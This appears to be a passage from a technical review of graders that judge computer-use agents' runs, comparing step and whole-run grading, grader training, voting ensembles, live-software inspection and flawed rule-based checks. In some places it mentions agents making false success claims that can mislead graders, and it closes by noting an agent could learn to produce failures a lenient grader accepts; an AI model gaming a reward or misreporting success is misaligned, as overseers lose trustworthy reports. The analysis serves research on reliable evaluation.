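A grader that scores steps after the run has ended can use later screenshots to judge earlier actions. *CUARewardBench* reports that graders are more lenient when they see only the run so far, because a harmful action can look reasonable until its consequences appear. The table compares the OpenCUA template, which stops at the graded step, with the SEAgent template, which covers the whole run. The results for the six general and computer-use models are mixed, however.

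| Grader | Wrong steps caught, run so far | Wrong steps caught, whole run | Accuracy, run so far | Accuracy, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 44.5% | 67.7% | 67.9% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 41.5% | 59.8% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 34.8% | 33.5% | 60.1% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.0% | 43.3% | 52.0% | 55.8% |
| GUI-OWL-32B | 50.6% | 26.8% | 61.6% | 59.5% |
| GUI-OWL-7B | 59.1% | 26.2% | 63.3% | 58.1% |

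When shown the whole run, only GLM-4.5V and Qwen2.5-VL-32B caught more wrong steps than before, and the two GUI-OWL models caught about half as many. GPT-5 and Qwen3.6-27B also became stricter in the later tests by Shang and colleagues, so stronger graders may be better at using an action's consequences to judge it, while weaker ones may be misled by the plausible work that follows.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the later screenshots, because the templates differ in other ways too. The SEAgent template's instructions encourage strictness, and the template omits the list of actions and the click markers, which makes each step harder to interpret. A clean test would change only where the run stops.

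Shang and colleagues came closer to such a test by changing how their grader groups the steps. Grading the whole run as one group was only slightly more accurate than grading blocks of five screenshots, while grouping steps by subgoal was clearly better. Seeing later evidence seems to help most when related steps have already been grouped together.

### Do click markers help?

The sources disagree about whether to mark each click on the screenshot. Lin and colleagues write in *CUARewardBench* that markers greatly reduce misunderstood actions, such as the overlooked click on "OK", but they give no figures. Sun and colleagues found that removing the markers, which were red circles, did not reduce accuracy, so they recommend leaving them out.

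The two findings are compatible. Lin and colleagues' grader had neither markers nor a list of actions when it made those errors. The graders in *OSReward* could read the actions in the text record, so the circle was mostly redundant. Wan and colleagues' result also fits, since naming the clicked element did not clearly improve a timeline that already described what had changed.

A marker might still help when the agent misses its target. On Ubuntu, the agents in *OSReward* describe the element they want to click, so "Save button" can appear in the text record even if the click landed beside the button. A marker shows where the click landed. Such cases could easily be missed in an average over 1,019 runs, where most failures involved bad planning.

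The sensible default is therefore to give the grader the list of actions and to add markers if it has to judge whether clicks hit their targets. Nobody seems to have tested markers specifically on missed clicks.

### Training a grader to be less trusting

Developers can also train the grader. Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd-9B, a small open model that judges whole runs, not individual steps. They built it in two stages of training from Qwen3.5-9B, which accepts almost everything.

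In the first stage, the model learned to imitate stronger graders. Several of these judged each run, and Sun and colleagues kept only the runs on which nearly all the graders agreed. This left about 70,000 runs and 96,600 training examples, each with a verdict and a written explanation, usually by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The second stage used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs. Most were false successes that the model still accepted in its default mode but sometimes caught when it sampled several answers. The model received 1 point for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format, and 0 for a badly formatted answer.

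On the hard runs, the trained grader caught 114 of the 198 failures instead of 28, raising failure recall from 14.1% to 57.6%. But it accepted only 57 of the 86 successes instead of 84, so success recall fell from 97.7% to 66.3%. Balanced accuracy rose from 55.9% to 61.9% on the hard runs and from 79.4% to 86.3% on the full set, where success recall fell by only 12 percentage points.

The result is useful for training agents because the grader is cheap. Sun and colleagues estimate that 51,200 verdicts, enough for a modest training run, would cost about $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B and $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. The grader also did reasonably well when Wan and colleagues tested it on CUAStepBench. Its F1 for whole runs was 68.4%, almost the same as that of CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini, though it rejected 37% of the successful runs.

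### Did it learn to see better or to accept less?

A grader can catch more failures simply by rejecting more runs. The question is whether OS-Shepherd-9B caught more than this would explain.

OS-Shepherd-9B can be compared with a grader that keeps the untrained model's verdicts but randomly turns some acceptances into rejections until its success recall is as low as OS-Shepherd-9B's. It can also be compared with the untrained model using a higher confidence threshold for accepting a run. The second comparison assumes, as in signal detection theory, that the model's confidence follows one bell curve for successful runs and another, with the same spread but a lower average, for failed runs. The untrained model's two original recalls then determine how far apart the curves are, which makes it possible to calculate the effect of raising the threshold.

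| Grader | Success recall, hard runs | Failure recall, hard runs | Success recall, all runs | Failure recall, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 97.7% | 14.1% | 98.9% | 59.9% |
| Untrained, extra rejections at random | 66.3% | 42% | 86.6% | 65% |
| Untrained, higher bar for acceptance | 66.3% | 69% | 86.6% | 92% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 66.3% | 57.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |

OS-Shepherd-9B did much better than random rejection, so its new rejections are clearly aimed at failures. But it did no better than the calculated result for the untrained model with a higher bar. Most or all of its improvement could therefore come from rejecting runs that the untrained model accepted with low confidence. The calculation is rough, especially for the hard runs, because the untrained model rejected only two of the 86 successes among them. It also doesn't mean that a developer could get the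 same result by asking the untrained model to be stricter.

Sun and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. They found that the first stage produced most of the gain in accuracy, while the second changed which errors the model made but left its ability to tell good runs from bad ones about the same. On three other benchmarks, the trained grader caught more failures but recognized slightly fewer successes, and its balanced accuracy stayed roughly the same. A larger model with 35 billion parameters, trained the same way, did only slightly better on the hard runs.

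The training data was also of limited help in teaching the model to read screens. If all the strong graders misread a screen in the same way, they agreed on a wrong label, and it went into the data. If only some of them misread it, the run was likely to be left out, so the model trained on fewer of the screens that are hardest to read.

In the second stage, Sun and colleagues trained only the language part of the model and froze the image encoder. Wan and colleagues also froze the image encoder when they trained SeekJudge-9B. The language part can still learn to use the encoder's output better, so both graders may have become somewhat better at reading the screen. But if the encoder loses a faint minus sign or the position of a small switch, training the language part cannot recover it.

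## Do second opinions or checks in the live software help?

Second opinions and checks in the live software both help. When several graders agree, their verdict is usually more reliable than a single grader's, but when they disagree, a vote is only somewhat better than guessing. Checks in the live software add evidence that the screenshots lack. They have made grades of whole runs clearly more accurate, but none of the systems discussed here uses them to grade single steps.

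### When graders agree

*CUARewardBench* tested an ensemble of three graders that gives a verdict only when all three agree. The step graders are GLM-4.5V with the SEAgent template, GLM-4.5V with the OpenCUA template, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the SEAgent template. For whole runs, the ensemble uses a template from the ZeroGUI project instead of OpenCUA's.

On the benchmark's 346 hard steps, 81.7% of the steps that the ensemble accepted were correct, and 85.1% of those it rejected were wrong. But it gave the right verdict on only 37.3% of all the steps, mostly because it abstained so often. The counts follow from the published percentages:

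| | Steps | Whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best single grader | 67.9% | 82.0% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote among the three | 69.7% | 83.1% |
| Cases where all three agree | 156 of 346 (45%) | 178 of 272 (65%) |
| Accuracy on those cases | 83% | 92% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote on the other cases | 59% | 67% |

Abstaining separates the easy steps from the hard ones, but it doesn't improve any grader's judgment. On the 190 disputed steps, GLM-4.5V with the OpenCUA template was right only 56% of the time.

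The mix of templates matters because the OpenCUA template makes GLM-4.5V lenient, so a rejection from it is strong evidence of a mistake. Removing this third grader lowered the share of rejected steps that were actually wrong from 85.1% to 69.1%. Running GLM-4.5V twice with the SEAgent template helped much less. The two runs agreed on about 85% of the steps and were right on 69% of those, while a single run was right on 67% of all the steps.

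The ensemble abstained more often on wrong steps (63%) than on correct ones (47%), and it caught 40 of the 164 wrong steps. Its rejections would be less reliable in an ordinary run, where far fewer than half the steps are wrong. If one step in ten were wrong and the ensemble's error rates stayed the same, only about 41% of its rejections would be right. The real figure is probably higher, because routine correct steps are easier to recognize.

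Lin and colleagues argue that developers can make up for the missing verdicts by collecting more runs. However, the extra verdicts will again be mostly on easy steps. The researchers did not train an agent with the ensemble, and they acknowledge that it might discard valuable examples.

### Graders tend to make the same mistakes

In *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues found that the top graders struggle with the same hard runs, and that their verdicts on whole runs agree with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71. If two graders are each right 90% of the time, this kappa implies that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 30% of the time, compared with 10% if their mistakes were independent.

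A majority vote of the top three graders was only about one point more accurate than the best grader alone, and it cost several times as much. If their mistakes had been independent, the vote would have reached about 97% accuracy, a gain of seven points. Choosing models from different companies barely helps, since agreement between graders (kappa) is 0.73 within a model family and 0.71 across families.

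This fits the results from *CUARewardBench*, where a majority vote gained one to two points. The gain is small because voting also covers the disputed cases. The unanimous ensemble looks much better because it leaves them out.

In *OSReward*, at least one grader in the pool was right for 99% of the runs. Sun and colleagues infer that the difficulty lies in knowing which grader to trust. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a pool with one grader that accepts every run and another that rejects every run would score 100%, and the actual pool includes some very lenient graders and some strict ones. Sun and colleagues suggest weighting graders by their confidence, but did not test this.

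Another option is to let one grader reason for longer, which helps weak graders most. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2.8 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.4.

The ensemble was wrong on 27 of the 156 steps where all three graders agreed. If all three misread the same small switch, their agreement makes the error harder to notice. The same is true of the agreed verdicts used to train OS-Shepherd.

### Voting or a better procedure?

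ZeroGUI, a system for training GUI agents, has a model grade each run's screenshots several times and takes a vote. It withholds the agent's written responses so that false claims in them cannot mislead the grader. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with WebJudge, which divides the judgment into three stages. On runs of 500 tasks, ZeroGUI agreed with human experts 76.6% of the time and WebJudge 90.0%.

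ZeroGUI and WebJudge made different kinds of errors, as their F1 scores of 66.5% and 77.3% show. If success is the positive class, as is usual, ZeroGUI accepted roughly 100 to 117 failed runs and rejected fewer than 20 successful ones. WebJudge was stricter, accepting fewer than 20 failed runs and rejecting between 31 and 50 successful ones.

ZeroGUI was still lenient despite voting, as expected, since repeated verdicts from one model share its bias. But the comparison doesn't show how ZeroGUI would have done without the vote, because the two methods also differ in their evidence and instructions. The experts were checking verdicts the graders had already given, which may have influenced their own.

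Developers can also test graders before adding them to a voting panel. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for graders that detect hallucinations in an agent's individual responses. Experts first label a set of responses, using eight labels for types of error and another for no serious error. Four of the error types involve perception, such as seeing a button that does not exist. Each candidate grader is scored on how often it names a label that the experts also gave, and only graders that score above a threshold join the panel. The panel then does an easier task, deciding only whether new responses contain a hallucination.

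A test like this can exclude graders that often fail to notice when an agent has misread the screen, but it cannot remove mistakes shared by all the graders that pass. Jin and colleagues also warn that a grader may do well on the test and still misjudge a new agent's responses. They reduce this risk by drawing the test and the later cases from similar tasks. The agent keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so the graders would probably need retesting.

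### Looking inside the software

More graders don't help if the recorded screenshots lack the evidence. In the version of the laptop example where the program fails to save the change, reopening the settings window would reveal the failure.

*VeriCUA* divides this work between a grader and an inspector, a separate agent that operates the live software after the run:

1. The grader reads the task, the list of actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five requirements and marks each as met, violated or unresolved.
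2. If all are met, it accepts the run. If any is violated, it rejects the run.
3. Otherwise, the inspector receives the unresolved requirements and looks for evidence, using at most 15 actions.
4. The inspector returns updated marks and screenshots, and the grader decides again. It can request a second inspection, but no more.

The success of a check in the live software depends a lot on what the grader asks the inspector to look for. In one task, the agent had to disable a presentation program's Presenter Console. When the request named only this condition, the inspector took nine steps and didn't find the setting. The inspector found it in two steps with VeriCUA's request, which also included the menu path, "Tools" and then "Options".

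VeriCUA trains the grader to choose its requests and decide when to stop, but leaves the inspector unchanged. GRPO normally compares several attempts from the same starting point. That is impractical here because an inspection can change the software, and repeating the agent's actions may not recreate the same final state. VeriCUA therefore inspects each final state once and compares rewards across different runs.

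A correct verdict earns 1.0 without an inspection and 0.7 with one. A wrong verdict earns −0.7 without an inspection and −0.3 with one, and failing to decide earns −1.0. Even an inspection that always revealed the truth would therefore raise the expected reward only if the grader were less than about 82% likely to be right without it. As a result, the grader learns to skip many inspections when it is fairly confident.

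### How much do live checks add?

The next table shows how often graders agreed with rule-based checks on whole runs. The prompted graders use the same inspection loop as VeriCUA-4B but have no special training for it.

| Grader | OSWorld (414 runs) | MobileWorld (100) | WebArena-Verified (100) | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI with a 4B model, no live checks | 71.5% | 73.0% | 51.0% | 65.2% |
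| Prompted 4B model | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| Prompted GPT-5.4 | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Prompted Kimi-K2.6 | 75.9% | 74.0% | 59.0% | 69.6% |
| VeriCUA-4B | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |

The developers conclude that a good checking strategy matters more than the size of the grader, since prompted models from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4 all average 68% to 70% across the tests. But on OSWorld, by far the largest test, GPT-5.4 beats the prompted 4B model by eight points and nearly matches VeriCUA-4B. The prompted models with 1 and 2 billion parameters average only 51% and 62%. Training clearly helps a small grader, but these results don't show that size is unimportant.

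Live checks account for much of VeriCUA's accuracy. On OSWorld, the trained 4B grader agreed with the rules on 74.1% of runs without the inspector and 82.0% with it. The gain is surprisingly large, given that hidden state explained only one of the 53 grading errors that Lin and colleagues sorted by cause. This may be partly because VeriCUA's grader starts with only the latest screenshots, so it lacks more of the evidence. A live check can also help when the evidence was in the record but hard to find or read, because the inspector can open the relevant page and look again.

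The effect on trained agents was smaller. Training Qwen3-VL-4B with VeriCUA's verdicts on 206 OSWorld tasks raised the share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts from 43.9% to 47.1%. The test covered those 206 tasks and 74 others, so the gain was about nine tasks out of 280. Training with the prompted version of the grader gained about five tasks, and training with ZeroGUI gained about four.

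Live checks probably contributed little to the difference between the trained and prompted versions of the grader. During the agent's training, the trained grader tried to use the inspector for only 4.3% of its verdicts, and the prompted one for 5.7%. The trained grader agreed with the rules more often overall (81.4% compared with 77.8%) and rejected fewer successful runs. Most of its disagreements were runs that it accepted but that failed under the rules.

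### Always inspect, or only when necessary?

ProRe always inspects the software. One model sets tasks for an inspector, then compares what the inspector finds with what the run's record suggests. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that this wastes effort when the record already contains the answer. Their system, VAGEN, starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough to reach a verdict, it looks at earlier screenshots. It operates the live software or runs commands only if those aren't enough either. The summary leaves out the agent's plans because they may contain mistakes that would mislead the grader.

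Cui and colleagues tested both systems on Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at 361 OSWorld tasks, with the same model as the grader. The accuracies below measure agreement with human verdicts, and the two error rates are calculated from the published scores.

| Grader | Live checks | Accuracy | Successful runs rejected | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | no | 83.7% | 12% | 25% |
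| Full record, including screenshots and actions | no | 84.7% | 11% | 24% |
| ProRe | yes | 87.3% | 9% | 19% |
| VAGEN | yes | 92.9% | 5% | 11% |

Checking the live software makes a grader less likely to accept failed runs. VAGEN, which can make these checks, accepted less than half as many failed runs as the graders that couldn't. When Cui and colleagues removed VAGEN's access to the live software, its agreement with the rule-based checks fell from 83.1% to 78.5%. VAGEN also used about half as many images as ProRe.

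VAGEN seems to need a strong model. In the VeriCUA tests, it averaged 64.0% with a 4B model, lower than the prompted version of VeriCUA with the same model.

VAGEN also gives the best evidence that live checks help in training. Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 6,000 generated tasks, with rewards from different graders. The model's success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN and to 30.5% with ProRe, the next best. VAGEN's lead is about 14 of the 361 tasks, larger than in most of the training comparisons described earlier. The researchers do not report repeating the training, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

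These checks take a lot of compute. With 16 runs for each of the 6,000 tasks, the grader has to give 96,000 verdicts. VAGEN averaged 15 to 17 steps per verdict in its tests, so the grader alone would take around 1.5 million steps.

SmartSnap, described earlier, needs no separate inspection because the agent collects the evidence itself. This could be cheaper, but Cui and colleagues point out that SmartSnap requires training the agent and the verification together, so a developer cannot simply add it to an existing agent.

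Live checks and second opinions can work together. Cui and colleagues ran VAGEN several times on the same final state, telling it not to change anything, and took a majority vote. Voting helped VAGEN more than it helped the other graders. The researchers suggest that each run can look for evidence in a different way, whereas graders that only read the record keep returning to the same screenshots.

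### Why a final check does not grade the steps

After a run, the live software shows its current state but not which action produced it. Suppose the agent in the laptop example clicks the switch in step 4, turning downloads on, and clicks it again in step 5. The inspector finds the switch off and accepts the run, but it can't detect that step 4 was a mistake.

When the final check reveals a failure, the grader still has to find its cause in the recorded screenshots, which the earlier tests on failed OSWorld runs showed is difficult. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that VAGEN doesn't grade individual steps, and they hope to use its verdicts as a starting point for doing so.

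A system could instead inspect the software after every step. Inspecting it during the run is risky because the inspector might change something before the agent continues. The alternative is to restore each earlier state afterward. Bu and colleagues restore states to generate training data, starting from a saved copy of the system and repeating the agent's actions. They turn off automatic updates and notifications so that the actions repeat more reliably, but they still have to discard runs where the software behaved differently.

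Restoring every state of a 20-step run this way would take 210 repeated actions before any inspection began. The inspector would then know exactly what each step changed, but the grader would still have to judge whether the change helped.

### The inspector can misread the screen too

VeriCUA's inspector reads screenshots, so it can make the same mistakes as any other grader. It might reopen the laptop's settings, misread the small switch as off and mark the requirement as met. The grader receives the inspector's screenshot and could notice the error. But it is told to accept the inspector's marks unless the image clearly contradicts them, and not to doubt them just because the evidence is ambiguous. A faint or tiny switch might not seem clear enough to overrule the inspector.

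A larger inspector did not help. Agreement on OSWorld stayed between 82.0% and 82.7% whether the inspector had 4, 9 or 35 billion parameters. This may be because most evidence is easy to read once the right page is open, or because the three models, which belong to one family, misread the same things.

Commands can avoid some misreadings because they return information such as a setting or a file size as text. VAGEN can run commands on desktop systems, but not in its Android tests. Removing commands lowered its agreement with the rules by only 1.1 points, while removing its ability to operate the graphical interface lowered it by 3.7. Much of the benefit of live checks therefore depends on reading screens correctly.

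### When the rule-based check is wrong

Many of these results depend on rule-based checks being correct. Cui and colleagues tested that assumption on the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reviewed every run that the rules had accepted and found no false successes. Two annotators reviewed the rejected runs and agreed that 34 had succeeded.

The rules had rejected about 159 runs, so roughly one rejection in five was wrong. The agent's success rate was about 65%, compared with 56% under the rules. This count is cautious because the rules' verdict stood whenever the annotators disagreed.

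In one case, the agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with commands instead of through the settings menu, and the rule did not recognize the result. In another, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain in it and chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the rule accepted only variants such as "Mount Hua.jpg". In a third, the instructions did not say where to add a column to a table, and the rule checked only one place.

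The rules wrongly rejected 34 runs, and errors like these make good graders look worse than they are. Even a perfect grader would have agreed with the rules on only 91% of the runs. VAGEN agreed with the rules on 83.1% and with people on 92.9%, so it must have accepted nearly all of those 34 runs.

The blind review of 71 disputed runs in *SeekJudge*, described earlier, suggested an error rate of about 5% for the rules, lower than the 9% here. The two figures are compatible because the review covered only disputed runs, so it could not find cases where the model and the rule made the same mistake.

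Some of the leniency researchers find when they compare graders with rules may therefore be correct grading. Sun and colleagues found that even the best graders disagreed with the rules on about a quarter of desktop runs, and 88% of the graders' apparent errors on OSWorld were false successes. If the rules wrongly rejected 9% of those runs too, those mistakes could explain around a third of the disagreement. The graders would still have a leniency bias, which also appears in *OSReward*'s human-labeled runs.

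Another problem with VeriCUA is that its grader was trained on the rules' verdicts. The grader lost reward whenever it correctly accepted a run that a rule had wrongly rejected, so part of its improvement on OSWorld may come from learning to match the rules, including their mistakes. Its gains on the mobile and web tests, which it had not trained on, suggest that it also learned something more general.

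For training agents, VAGEN and the rules are about equally informative on the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. *J*, the earlier measure of how much training signal survives random errors, is about 0.84 for VAGEN and 0.86 for the rules. But the rules rejected 14% of the successful runs and accepted none of the failures, while VAGEN rejected 5% of the successes and accepted 11% of the failures. The rules may discourage an agent from using valid but unexpected methods. VAGEN's errors may be more harmful, because an agent could learn to produce the kinds of failure VAGEN accepts.
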